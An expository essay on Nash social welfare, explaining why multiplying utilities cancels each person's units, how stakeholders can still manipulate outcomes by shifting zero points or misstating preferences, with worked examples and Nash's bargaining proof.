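# Nash social welfare, scale invariance and the strategic rescaling of rewards

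## Units, zeros and ways of combining several people's utilities

Nash social welfare, or Nash welfare for short, ranks outcomes that affect several people by multiplying their utilities. A person's utility is a number for how good an outcome is for that person, and the outcome with the largest product ranks highest. With n people, the n-th root of the product is the geometric mean of their utilities, which ranks outcomes in the same order. The measure is named after John Nash, whose paper *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) singled out the outcome with the largest product as the fair bargain between two people. Economists and computer scientists now use it to divide goods, to judge voting rules and to train AI systems on the wishes of several people.

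Under Nash social welfare, multiplying one person's utilities by a positive constant doesn't change which outcome ranks highest, so a person gains nothing by reporting every number ten times too high. How much protection this gives depends on what the numbers measure and what else a person could misreport.

### What a utility number measures

Choices between sure things reveal little more than the order of a person's preferences. Someone who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk has ranked three drinks, but the numbers 100, 0 and −8 fit that ranking as well as 3, 2 and 1 do, as the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other ordinalists concluded that the size of a utility number means nothing. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern responded in 1944 with a method that also uses preferences between gambles.

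Suppose we assign milk a utility of 0 and tea a utility of 1. To find the utility of coffee, we offer the person a choice between coffee for certain and a lottery that gives tea with some probability and milk otherwise, and we vary the probability until she is indifferent. If that happens when the probability of tea is 1/5, coffee has utility 1/5, which is the lottery's expected utility. For a drink she prefers to tea, such as champagne, we find a lottery between champagne and milk that she likes exactly as much as tea. If that lottery gives each drink with probability 1/2, champagne has utility 2.

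The method works only for people whose preferences are consistent. The person must be able to compare any two options, and her rankings must not be circular. No outcome may be so good or so bad that no lottery can balance it. Replacing one prize in a lottery with something at least as good must not make the lottery worse, and only the final probabilities may matter, not the number of stages in the gamble. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a person has a utility function that ranks lotteries by their expected utility, and that this function is unique apart from two arbitrary choices, which here were the 0 for milk and the 1 for tea. In Nash's notation, if u represents someone's preferences then so does au + b, for any positive a and any b, where a changes the unit and b moves the zero.

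Celsius and Fahrenheit differ only in their unit and their zero. Since 10°C is 50°F and 20°C is 68°F, the second temperature has twice as many degrees as the first in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit. Comparisons between gaps hold on both scales, so the step from 10°C to 20°C equals the step from 20°C to 30°C on either thermometer. In the same way, coffee lies a fifth of the way from milk to tea whichever scale we use, and this is a fact about the drinker, but tea has five times the utility of coffee only because we set milk at zero.

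According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, justifying a less arbitrary zero would require showing that a rational person's preferences single out some option as the one worth zero. For bargaining, Nash thought it natural to give zero to the outcome in which the two parties do not cooperate, which fixes the constant b but leaves the scale factor a free. The zero is also arbitrary in reward models, networks that score a language model's answers in place of human judges, because adding a constant to every score does not change the ranking of the answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) therefore shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial system scored 0 on average.

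When several people are involved, each has her own a and b. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists this case as cardinal measurability with no interpersonal comparability. "A gains more than B loses" then has no meaning, since changing A's unit could reverse it. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that, with more than two outcomes, no rule based on such utilities alone can do all of the following: handle every possible set of utilities, produce a complete and consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, compare two outcomes using only the utilities in those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. Rules for combining utilities therefore need more information. A sum needs a common unit, finding the worst-off person needs comparable levels, and a product needs a meaningful zero for each person.

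### The power mean

The sum, the product and the worst-off rule all belong to one family. Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, use it to ask which voting rules yield the most welfare. For utilities u₁ to uₙ and an exponent p, the power mean is

$$
M_p = \begin{cases} \left(\dfrac{u_1^p + \dots + u_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p} & \text{if } p \neq 0 \\[2ex] \left(u_1 u_2 \cdots u_n\right)^{1/n} & \text{if } p = 0 \end{cases}
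$$

At p = 1 it is the ordinary mean, which ranks outcomes exactly as the sum does; economists call this utilitarian welfare. At p = 0 it is the geometric mean, and so gives the Nash ranking. As p goes to minus infinity it approaches the smallest utility in the group, known as egalitarian or Rawlsian welfare. (As p goes to plus infinity it approaches the largest, which Armstrong and Mattei include mainly as a special case and describe as largely a measure of unfairness.)

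Suppose one outcome gives two people utilities of 1 and 9, and another gives them 4 each. The ordinary mean is higher for the unequal outcome (5 versus 4). The geometric mean is higher for the equal one (4 versus 3), and so is the minimum (4 versus 1). The power mean with exponent p = 1/2 is 4 for both. A lower exponent gives more weight to whoever has less.

The separate line for p = 0 is the limit as p approaches zero. As Moulin explains in *Cardinal Welfarism*, zᵖ is approximately 1 + p log z when p is near zero, so ranking by a sum of powers becomes ranking by a sum of logarithms, which is the logarithm of a product.

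Moulin also derives the family from requirements on a fair ranking. People whose utility is the same in two outcomes should not affect how the two compare. Multiplying everybody's utilities by the same constant should not change the ranking. A transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one that narrows the gap and leaves the total unchanged should never count as a loss. A continuous ranking that meets these requirements, rises with each person's utility and does not depend on who has which utility must be the ranking of some power mean with p no greater than 1.

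The requirement about multiplying is easy to confuse with scale invariance. Every power mean satisfies the requirement about multiplying, which concerns a change of unit for everyone at once, as when a whole group switches from dollars to cents. Only the geometric mean also satisfies scale invariance, which concerns a change of unit for one person alone.

All this assumes that no utility is negative. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025), which applies the family to AI systems that learn from several rewards at once, allows only strictly positive values, and *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025) restricts the geometric mean to non-negative ones. Without such a restriction, utilities of −3 and −2 would rank above utilities of 1 and 5, because the first pair multiplies to 6 and the second to 5.

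### Two stakeholders and one policy

Suppose two stakeholders, A and B, share control of a policy, the rule that determines how a shared system acts. A's share of control is x, a number between 0 and 1. A gets utility x and B gets 1 − x. The sum of their utilities is always x + (1 − x) = 1, so maximizing it doesn't favor any value of x. The geometric mean and the minimum of the two utilities both peak at x = 1/2.

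Now A reports 10x instead of x. The sum becomes 10x + (1 − x) = 1 + 9x, which is largest at x = 1, so A takes full control. Even a factor of 1.01 would be enough. B can respond by reporting 100(1 − x), which moves the maximum to x = 0, and A can respond with a still larger factor. An honest report loses to any exaggeration, and there is no limit to how far each person can gain by exaggerating more than the other.

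This is strategic rescaling, which means multiplying all of one's reported utilities by a constant to change the outcome. Aziz, in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, describes the same thing in the division of goods, where an agent who reports the highest utility for every item gets every item under a rule that maximizes the sum of utilities. He adds that maximizing the minimum utility instead favors whoever scales her utilities down the most. In the example, A would get only 1/11 under that rule by reporting 10x, but 10/11 by reporting x/10.

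For exponents below 1 the whole pattern fits in one line. If A multiplies her reports by k, setting the derivative of (kx)ᵖ + (1 − x)ᵖ to zero gives

$$
\frac{x}{1-x} = k^{\,p/(1-p)}
$$

| Exponent | A honest | A reports 10x | A reports x/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (ordinary mean) | any x | 1 | 0 |
| p = 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| p = 0 (geometric mean) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| p = −1 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
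| p → −∞ (minimum) | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The entries are the values of x that each rule picks. In the table, A gains by overstating utilities for every positive exponent and by understating them for every negative one. The row for p = 0 does not change because A's factor multiplies every candidate product equally. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) singles out this property of Nash welfare as remarkable.

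Strategic rescaling is more worrying because no record of A's behaviour, however long, could show that the report of 10x was false. Since x and 10x represent the same preferences, A would accept and refuse exactly the same lotteries under either. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, raise this problem for AI systems that serve several people with different reward functions, which serve as utilities here. Doubling one person's reward function can change the policy that maximizes the sum of rewards but not that person's own best policy, so an observer who infers rewards from behaviour cannot recover the scale.

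A difference in scale can do this damage even when nobody lies. In *Two is better than one* (2026), researchers trained a language model on two automatic rewards, one ranging from 0 to 1 and the other with a scale that depended on the size of the model's vocabulary. When they simply combined the two, the second dominated the training signal by roughly a factor of ten and the first had almost no effect.

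Another remedy is to put everyone's reports on a common scale beforehand, for example by making each person's utilities add up to 1. Aziz defends it partly because it blocks this trivial kind of manipulation.

### Four kinds of lie

A stakeholder who wants to manipulate a rule can misreport the zero of their utility scale as well as its unit. Suppose A adds a constant c to every utility they report, which is equivalent to naming a different outcome as the one worth zero. All values of x still tie under the sum, because (x + c) + (1 − x) equals 1 + c for every x. But the shift can change which x maximizes the product, because the product measures each person's gains from their zero.

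Both of these lies leave A's reported preferences between lotteries unchanged, but a lie about relative preferences alters them. Suppose A finds half of the control exactly as good as a coin toss between all of it and none. If she reports x² instead of x, she claims that half of the control is worth only a quarter of the whole, and no choice of a and b turns x into x². When there are several goods to divide, an agent tells the same lie by shifting reported value from one good to another. *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) isolates this lie by using a rule that rescales each agent's reports to a fixed total and then maximizes the sum, so agents cannot lie about their units. In some cases, an agent who knows one other agent's report can still gain without risk by placing her whole total on a single good.

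A person can overstate one preference relative to her others, which is different from changing the unit by multiplying all her utilities by ten. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which studies language models that learn from the judgments of many human labelers, gives an example. One labeler disagrees with all the others and overstates a preference about a feature that matters to nobody, including her. Under one existing training method, this can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad.

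Finally, A can be counted as several people. The power means depend only on utility levels and not on whose they are, a property that Moulin calls symmetry and treats as basic fairness. As a result, entering A under a second name has the same effect as adding a second person who agrees with A. If A enters twice, the sum becomes 2x + (1 − x), which is largest when A takes everything. The product becomes x · x · (1 − x), which peaks at x = 2/3. The minimum still peaks at x = 1/2, since the duplicate is never worse off than the original.

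Any attractive rule is unlikely to stop every lie. Economists call a rule strategyproof if no one can ever gain by misreporting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that only dictatorships are strategyproof among rules that accept any rankings from voters, always pick a single winner and can pick at least three different winners. Nash welfare uses numbers rather than rankings, so the theorem does not directly settle whether it is strategyproof. Still, the theorem is a reason to consider each kind of lie separately, and to ask whether the geometric mean stops people from gaining by changing the unit, changing the zero, misstating relative preferences or counting as several people.

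## Why multiplying utilities cancels each person's units

Nash illustrated his bargaining rule with two people, Bill and Jack, who can swap goods but have no money. He gave each good a utility for each man and added the utilities of the goods in a bundle to get the bundle's utility for that man.

| Good | Owner | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
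| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

Each man's utility is set to zero when there is no trade, so the product multiplies their gains from trading. It is largest when Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat in return for the pen, toy and knife. Bill receives goods worth 20 to him and gives up goods worth 8, a gain of 12. Jack receives goods worth 9 to him and gives up goods worth 4, a gain of 5, so the product is 60.

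If Jack multiplies all his numbers by ten, his gain from this trade becomes 50 and the product becomes 600. But his gain from every other trade is also ten times as large, so every product grows tenfold and the same trade stays on top. In general, if each person i multiplies her utilities by a positive constant kᵢ, the constants come out in front:

$$
(k_1u_1)(k_2u_2)\cdots(k_nu_n) = (k_1k_2\cdots k_n)\; u_1u_2\cdots u_n
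$$

The number in front is the same for every outcome, so it cannot change how the outcomes rank, including which one wins. This holds for any set of outcomes, whether or not people can compromise through lotteries.

Logarithms give a second proof. Ranking by the product is the same as ranking by the sum of the logarithms, and

$$
\log(k\,u_1) + \log u_2 + \dots + \log u_n = \log k + \left(\log u_1 + \dots + \log u_n\right)
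$$

Taking logarithms turns a change of unit into an added constant, which a sum ignores. (It does nothing similar for a change of zero, since log(u + c) is not log u plus a constant.)

Multiplying one person's utility by a constant also leaves ratios of Nash welfare unchanged, because the constant multiplies both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Game theorists use a ratio called the price of anarchy to measure how much worse off a group is when everyone pursues their own interest than under the best coordinated outcome. In an example from *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026), rescaling one player's utility changes this ratio when welfare is a sum of utilities but not when it is a product.

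Jack has no such reason to be honest if the rule maximizes the sum of utilities. If he multiplies his numbers by eleven, they exceed Bill's for every good, including the pen (11 against 10), so he gets all nine goods.

### Where the exponent comes from

In the earlier example, where A's share of control is x, a report of kx turns A's term in the sum of powers into kᵖxᵖ, so her factor acts as a weight of kᵖ. The best x then satisfies

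$$
k^p x^{p-1} = (1-x)^{p-1}
$$

which rearranges to the earlier formula, x/(1 − x) = k^(p/(1−p)). The weight kᵖ is above 1 for an exaggerator when p is positive and below 1 when p is negative. At p = 0 it is 1 for every k.

Raising p above zero can make the shares much more sensitive to misreporting than lowering it below zero. At p = 0.9 the exponent in the formula is 9, and overstating by only 10 percent raises A's share from 0.50 to 0.70. At p = 0.1 the exponent is 1/9, and even a tenfold exaggeration raises it only to 0.56. For negative p the exponent always lies between 0 and −1, so understating by a factor of ten improves the ratio of the shares by less than a factor of ten. If B multiplies his reports by m, the shares depend only on k/m, so equal exaggerations cancel.

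The same reasoning applies beyond dividing one resource. Suppose a group ranks outcome v above outcome u, and A prefers u. With a positive exponent, A's contribution to the comparison is kᵖ(u_Aᵖ − v_Aᵖ). This grows without limit as k grows, while everyone else's contributions do not change, so a large enough k lets her win any comparison between two outcomes. With a negative exponent, a small enough k does the same. At p = 0, her contribution is log u_A − log v_A, which does not contain k. Moulin sets this result as an exercise, for strictly positive utilities.

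He also shows why that restriction matters. Leximin refines the minimum rule by comparing the worst-off people first and, if they tie, moving on to the next worst-off. Suppose four people have utilities (1, 4, 4, 0) in one outcome and (0, 4, 4, 2) in another. Leximin picks the second, since both have a minimum of 0 and the next lowest number is 2 rather than 1. If the first person triples her reported utilities, leximin picks the first outcome, which she prefers. So exaggeration can help someone even under a rule that normally rewards understatement. But if the rule can mix the two outcomes, the same exaggeration lowers the probability of her preferred outcome from 2/3 to 2/5.

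### The weights inside the product

The trade that maximizes the product for Bill and Jack also maximizes a weighted sum, with each man's weight equal to one divided by his gain. Bill's weight is 1/12 and Jack's is 1/5. With these weights, the knife is worth 6/12 = 0.50 to Bill and 2/5 = 0.40 to Jack, so it goes to Bill. The ball is worth 0.17 to Bill and 0.20 to Jack, so it goes to Jack. Assigning the remaining items the same way reproduces the trade.

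When Jack multiplies his numbers by ten, his gain becomes 50 and his weight falls to 1/50. The knife is still worth 0.40 to him (20/50), because inflating a scale lowers its weight by the same factor.

To see why this works in general, let u\* be the outcome with the largest product, and suppose people can mix outcomes through lotteries or by sharing. Moving a small fraction ε of the way from u\* towards some other outcome u changes the sum of logarithms by approximately

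$$
\varepsilon \sum_i \frac{u_i - u_i^*}{u_i^*}
$$

This cannot be positive, or u\* would not be the best outcome. Each of its terms is one person's percentage gain or loss, so no move away from the Nash optimum can make the percentage gains add up to more than the percentage losses. It also follows that the sum of uᵢ/uᵢ\* is never more than n, its value at u\*, so u\* maximizes the sum of utilities with weights 1/uᵢ\*. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that engineers know the sum of logarithms as the proportional fairness objective.

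With these weights, everyone's weighted utility at u\* is 1. No other outcome can give everyone more than 1, because the weighted sum would then exceed n. So u\* also maximizes the weighted minimum. Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, bases his case for the Nash solution on the fact that people's utilities can be rescaled so that the utilitarian and the egalitarian choose the same outcome.

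The argument requires that options can be mixed. In the earlier choice between utilities of (4, 4) and (1, 9), the first has the higher product. The implied weights are then 1/4 each, but with those weights the second has the higher sum, 2.5 against 2. Without mixing, the product rule is still scale invariant, but the option it selects may not maximize the weighted sum.

An arbitrator also cannot fix the weights in advance. The weights 1/12 and 1/5 come from the solution, and they protect it from exaggeration only because they change with the reports. If the arbitrator announced them before collecting the reports, the method would be an ordinary weighted sum, and Jack could exaggerate as before.

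### Nash's theorem

Nash asked what bargain two rational people would accept as fair, and derived the product of their utilities as the answer. He assumed that each knew the other's tastes fully, so he did not need to consider lying. Units do not affect his solution because preferences do not determine them, and protection against exaggeration is a by-product.

He represented a bargaining situation by a set S of points (u₁, u₂), one for each outcome the two could agree on, with no cooperation at (0, 0). Since they can also agree on a lottery, S contains the whole line between any two of its points. It is bounded, it includes its own edge, and it contains points at which both gain. He then required three things of the solution:

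- If another point of S gives both people more than some point does, that point is not the solution.
- If a larger set T contains S, and the solution for T lies in S, it is also the solution for S. Removing options that nobody would have chosen changes nothing.
- If S is symmetric, meaning that swapping the two utilities of any point in S gives another point in S, the solution gives both people the same utility. He described this as equality of bargaining skill.

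Scale invariance is not on this list because it is already part of the set-up. The graph of S is determined only up to the choice of units, so a solution that depended on the units would be meaningless. Later authors usually state scale invariance as a separate condition, and the proof relies heavily on it.

The proof begins with the point of S that has the largest product. There is only one such point, because the midpoint of two different points with the same product has a higher product. We then choose the units so that this point becomes (1, 1). It still has the largest product, by the invariance shown above.

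After the rescaling, no point of S can have u₁ + u₂ greater than 2. Suppose there were one, and write it as (1 + s, 1 + t) with s + t positive. Going a small fraction ε of the way towards it from (1, 1) gives the product

$$
(1+\varepsilon s)(1+\varepsilon t) = 1 + \varepsilon(s+t) + \varepsilon^2 st
$$

which is greater than 1 when ε is small enough. That contradicts the choice of (1, 1) as the point with the largest product.

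So S lies entirely on one side of the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. Draw a large square with one side on that line, symmetric about the diagonal u₁ = u₂ and big enough to enclose S. The square is symmetric, so its solution lies on the diagonal. That solution must be (1, 1), the only point on the diagonal for which no other point in the square is better for both people. Since (1, 1) also belongs to S, it is the solution for S. Changing back to the original units finishes the proof.

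If we could not change each person's units separately, the argument would cover only sets whose best point already gives both people the same utility. In *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, Nakamura (2025) keeps the condition about removing options but requires only that the choice stay the same when everyone's utilities are multiplied by the same factor. Several rules then qualify, including those that maximize the product, the sum and the minimum of utilities.

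Weakening the condition about removing options allows different solutions, such as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. It divides each person's utility by the most that person could get from any available outcome, then maximizes the smallest of these fractions. Dividing by the maximum cancels each person's units, as multiplying utilities does. Eckart, Psomas and Verma (2024) use a similar idea in *On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores* to make the other power means scale invariant.

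Dividing each person's utility by their maximum lets options nobody would choose affect the outcome. In an example from Moulin, Ann and Bob share two vitamins, each could get at most 20, and both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give them 10 apiece. Bob then becomes worse at absorbing one of the vitamins, and his maximum falls to 15. The outcome (10, 10) is still available and still has the highest product, so the Nash solution does not change. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to 11.4 for Ann and 8.6 for Bob, even though neither rule would have picked any of the outcomes that were lost.

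### From a choice to a complete ranking

Nash's theorem selects one outcome. Ranking all of them takes a slightly different argument, which is short when utilities are positive. If the ranking ignores names, the utilities (3, 1) and (1, 3) must tie. Multiplying the first person's utilities by three in both outcomes gives (9, 1) and (3, 3), which must still tie under scale invariance. Both have a product of 9. The same method shows that any two outcomes with equal products tie, for any number of people. If raising somebody's utility must also count as an improvement, the ranking has to follow the product.

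In *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, Nakamura and Kaneko (1979) gave an early result of this kind (Kenjiro Nakamura is not the Nakamura of 2025). They assumed that some outcome, the origin, is among the worst for everybody, and measured welfare from there. Under that assumption, they proved that Nash welfare is the only social welfare function that meets their criteria of rationality. According to Moulin, scale invariance singles out the product even among rankings that let unaffected people influence a comparison. The usual derivation of the power means excludes such rankings.

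If the ranking may treat people differently, scale invariance still leads to a product, but each person's utility has its own exponent, as in u₁²u₂. If utilities can also be negative, a formula of this type still applies within each combination of signs, provided that the ranking is continuous there and places an outcome higher when it is better for everyone. Comparing outcomes with different combinations of signs may require a separate ranking of the combinations. This is one reason most authors require a zero point below which nobody's utility falls.

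*Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) applies these ideas to traffic control. The planner first fixes a reference cost for every driver and measures savings from it. If each driver's costs have their own unit and zero point, the only admissible ranking is the Nash one, which multiplies the drivers' savings. If the drivers share a unit, a family of rankings is admissible, including the Nash ranking.

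*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) argues that it can mislead to recommend Nash welfare as a good compromise between efficiency and fairness, as authors often do. Its reason is that trading off efficiency against fairness requires people's utilities to be comparable, and the strongest case for multiplying utilities is that they may not be.

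### When one person really has more at stake

Suppose A and B are sharing a painkiller. A is in severe pain, B has a mild headache, and each dose does A ten times as much good. If A's share is x, then in a common unit A's utility is 10x and B's is 1 − x. Maximizing the product gives each of them half, just as it would if both had a mild headache. The factor of 10 doesn't affect the split, whether A really benefits that much more or is lying about it.

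*Rational Bargaining* (2026) raises the same objection for utilities that measure what people would pay. The scale of these utilities carries information, but scale invariance would treat two people who value an item very differently as if they both valued it at $50. The paper drops the condition to arrive at the utilitarian sum, which here is the economic surplus. Nakamura also finds scale invariance questionable when the aim is to maximize an already chosen welfare index rather than to reflect the parties' bargaining power.

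One can defend scale invariance even while accepting that utilities are comparable. Nakamura's *Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills* (2025) does so by treating it as a principle about effort. Ann and Bob divide some capital, and Ann produces more with it. If both had the same opportunities and Ann worked harder at her skills, then doubling all her achievable utilities should double the utility she ends up with. But if her advantage comes from talent or rich parents, Nakamura accepts that Bob should receive extra capital in compensation. On this reading, scale invariance is a moral claim that holds only in some circumstances. It would not apply to the painkiller example, because severe pain is not the result of effort.

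The better defence is that an arbitrator cannot verify the scale of someone's utility from her reports or her choices between lotteries. Suppose a rule gives A more when her true utility is 10x rather than x. If the rule relies only on reports, someone whose utility is x can report 10x and receive the same treatment, and her choices between lotteries will never reveal the exaggeration. A rule that relies only on reports therefore cannot both respond to real intensity and resist strategic rescaling. This does not make the equal split of the painkiller fair, but it does mean that A needs something other than her own numbers to support her claim.

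Moulin contrasts a person's distance from a fire station, or the vitamins she needs to stay healthy, with her taste for art or cake, which no common scale can measure. An arbitrator can use measurable evidence to set the exponents on people's utilities. If a doctor's examination justifies giving A ten times the other patient's weight, the rule maximizes x¹⁰(1 − x), where x is A's share of the drug, and gives her 10/11 of it. A still cannot change the result by rescaling her reported utilities, because a factor of k multiplies the product for every outcome by k¹⁰.

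Payments can also make intensity count. Nash observed that when the bargainers can use money, and its value to them is roughly proportional to the amount, they should make the trade with the largest total gain and use cash to give each the same profit. If the numbers in Bill and Jack's table were dollars, the total gain of $18 would leave each of them $9 ahead. If Jack then claimed that every good was worth ten times as many dollars to him, he would get all five of Bill's goods, which are really worth $10 to him, but would have to pay $56 to equalize the reported profits. He would do better to understate his values. If he valued the book at $3 instead of $4, he would still get it and end up 50 cents better off than if he had been honest. Scale invariance doesn't prevent this kind of lie, which is about how much he wants the book relative to money.

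## Why the choice of zero still changes the outcome

Suppose the two outcomes again give A and B utilities of (1, 9) and (4, 4), but A changes the numbers she reports.

| A's utilities | Product for (1, 9) | Product for (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 10 × 9 = 90 | 40 × 4 = 160 |
| Raised by 10 | 11 × 9 = 99 | 14 × 4 = 56 |

Multiplying A's utilities by ten leaves the equal outcome ahead, but adding ten to them puts the unequal one ahead. This happens because the order depends on the ratio between each person's utilities in the two outcomes, and adding a constant changes that ratio. Originally, A's utility is 4 times as high in the equal outcome and B's is 2.25 times as high in the unequal one, so the equal outcome wins. After the addition, A's utilities are 14 and 11, so hers is only 1.27 times as high in the equal outcome, and the unequal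 one wins. Adding more than 1.4 to her utilities reverses the order.

The choice of zero also matters when A and B share control of a policy. If A's share is x and she reports a utility of x + c, the product (x + c)(1 − x) peaks at x = (1 − c)/2. Adding 0.2 to her utilities lowers her share from 0.5 to 0.4, and subtracting 0.2 raises it to 0.6. Adding a constant hurts A because she then appears to be well above zero already.

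### Distant and nearby zeros

Suppose we lower everyone's zero, so that each person's utility uᵢ becomes uᵢ + cᵢ for some large constant cᵢ. Then

$$
\log(u_i + c_i) = \log c_i + \log\left(1 + \frac{u_i}{c_i}\right) \approx \log c_i + \frac{u_i}{c_i}
$$

The term log cᵢ is the same for every outcome, so the ranking approaches that of a weighted sum, with weights 1/cᵢ. If the constants are equal, this is the same ranking as the ordinary sum gives. In the example, adding c to both people's utilities gives products of c² + 10c + 9 for the unequal outcome and c² + 8c + 16 for the equal one. The coefficients 10 and 8 are the sums of the original utilities, and the unequal outcome, which has the larger sum, ranks higher once c exceeds 3.5.

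A distant zero therefore removes most of the priority that Nash welfare gives to whoever has less, while a nearby zero increases it. As with Bill and Jack, each person's weight is one divided by her gain, or 1/(uᵢ − dᵢ), where uᵢ is her utility and dᵢ is her baseline. If A gets 4 and her baseline is 0, another 0.1 raises the product by 2.5 percent. If her baseline is 3.9, the same 0.1 doubles the product, which would justify taking up to half of B's gain to provide it. As the baseline approaches 4, her weight grows without limit.

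### Outcomes and numbers as baselines

Whether it matters that someone adds a constant to her reports depends on how the rule defines zero. If the baseline is an outcome d, such as no trade, then A's gain from an outcome x is u(x) − u(d). If she reports au + b instead of u, her gain becomes

$$
\left[a\,u(x) + b\right] - \left[a\,u(d) + b\right] = a\left[u(x) - u(d)\right]
$$

If the baseline is a fixed outcome d, the constant b cancels and a multiplies every product equally, so A can't affect the result by changing her unit or her zero. She can still misstate how good d is compared with the other outcomes, but that is a lie about her preferences. If the baseline is a fixed number, b stays in the formula.

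Before trading, Jack owns goods worth 6 to him, and after the trade that Nash's rule selects, he owns goods worth 11. If he adds 100 to the utility of every bundle he might own, these figures become 106 and 111, and his gain is still 5. Now suppose the arbitrator multiplies the men's total utilities instead of their gains, with zero as the baseline. If both men report honestly, the same trade still has the largest product, 24 × 11 = 264. If Jack adds 100, the largest product is 34 × 100 = 3,400, and Bill gets all nine goods.

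Adding a constant to the utility of every good changes the owner's preferences between bundles of different sizes, while adding it to the utility of every bundle leaves them unchanged. *Scale invariance versus translation variance in Nash bargaining problem* (2011) raises the utility of a bike from 8 to 13 and that of a book from 2 to 7, finds that people may then refuse trades they used to accept, and concludes that we must not add constants at all. But the example adds 5 to each good, and therefore 10 to a bundle of two, so it doesn't rule out adding the same constant to every bundle.

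We can also describe a baseline outcome in terms of the risks that people would take. Suppose some bad state is worth 0 to both A and B. A finds (1, 9) as good as a lottery that gives (4, 4) with probability 1/4 and the bad state otherwise, so she would accept up to a 3/4 chance of the bad state to get (4, 4) instead of (1, 9). B would accept up to a 5/9 chance of it to get (1, 9) instead of (4, 4). For two people, the outcome with the larger product is the one preferred by the person who would accept the larger risk, which here is A. If the bad state were ten units worse for A, she would accept a risk of only 3/14, and (1, 9) would win. *The ordinal Nash social welfare function* bases a ranking on probabilities of this kind and applies it even to people who do not maximize expected utility.

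The difference between an outcome and the number assigned to it also matters outside Nash welfare. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, object that the standard theory ranks outcomes by utility numbers without recording what those numbers mean. In their example, a planner chooses between (40, 70) and (50, 50). She maximizes the sum as long as everyone reaches a minimum acceptable level, which is 25 on the current scale, and otherwise gives priority to the worst-off person, so she picks (40, 70). Then everyone's welfare actually halves, to (20, 35) and (25, 25), and she picks the equal outcome because 20 is below the minimum. If she then halves the unit of measurement, the numbers return to (40, 70) and (50, 50), and the minimum becomes 50. Changing the unit affects nobody's welfare, so she should still pick the equal outcome. No rule that uses only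 the numbers can do this, because the same numbers led her to pick (40, 70) before.

Morreau and Weymark solve this by making the scales part of the rule's input. The planner may rank outcomes as she likes on one scale, but must then translate that ranking correctly to every other scale. For Nash welfare, this means subtracting the baseline's value on the scale in use.

### Candidates for the zero

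Even if everyone agrees that the baseline should be an outcome, they may disagree about which one. In *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, Vartiainen (2007) imagines two roommates who share the only available apartment in town and are negotiating rules for cleaning, cooking, music and guests. If they don't reach an agreement, they will still live together and settle into some pattern of behaviour, but we can't say which.

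Suppose the roommates, Ruth and Sam, have four stable arrangements, with utilities of (4, 10), (10, 4), (0, 6) and (6, 0), Ruth's first. They can also draw lots to choose among them. The efficient agreements are then (4, 10), (10, 4) and the lotteries between these two, including a coin toss that gives each roommate an expected utility of 7.

| Baseline | Zeros for Ruth and Sam | Selected outcome |
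|---|---|---|
| No agreement, if it would lead to (0, 6) | 0 and 6 | (4, 10) |
| No agreement, if it would lead to (6, 0) | 6 and 0 | (10, 4) |
| Losing the apartment, if worth −6 to each | −6 and −6 | (7, 7) |
| Each person's worst available alternative | 0 and 0 | (7, 7) |
| Each person's best available alternative | 10 and 10 | (4, 10) and (10, 4) tie |
| A reference point chosen with the solution | several pairs | all efficient agreements tie |

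Nash measured each party's gain relative to what they would get without an agreement. The argument for this in bargaining is that either party can refuse a deal, so nobody has to accept less than that. This choice of zero favours whoever would do better without a deal, which is Sam in the first row of the table and Ruth in the second. It also gives people a reason to influence what would happen if talks failed.

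Nakamura and Kaneko set zero at a state that is among the worst for everybody, so no gain is negative. None of the four arrangements qualifies, because Ruth's worst one gives Sam 6 and Sam's worst one gives Ruth 6. The roommates would need a state outside the list, such as both losing the apartment. If that is worth −6 to Ruth but 0 to Sam, who could move in with his parents, the rule selects (4, 10). Setting zero at a state that is among the worst for both roommates can therefore still favour the one who would suffer less in it.

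Sprumont (2017), in *Relative Nash Welfarism*, sets each person's zero at her own worst available alternative and ranks lotteries by the product of expected utilities, so he doesn't need a common worst state. Ruth's zero then comes from one arrangement and Sam's from another. The result depends on which alternatives are on the list, and no longer on what would happen without an agreement. Suppose A and B can choose between alternatives with utilities (1, 9), (4, 4) and (0, 0). Both zeros come from (0, 0), and (4, 4) wins. Adding (−10, 5) lowers A's zero by ten and makes (1, 9) win, even though nobody would choose the new alternative.

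Sprumont limits this effect with an axiom he calls Independence of Harmless Expansions. Under this axiom, adding an alternative must not change the ranking of existing lotteries if each person finds it at least as good as the one she originally found worst. He proves that his rule is the only one that satisfies this axiom, treats people alike and ranks one lottery above another when everyone prefers it.

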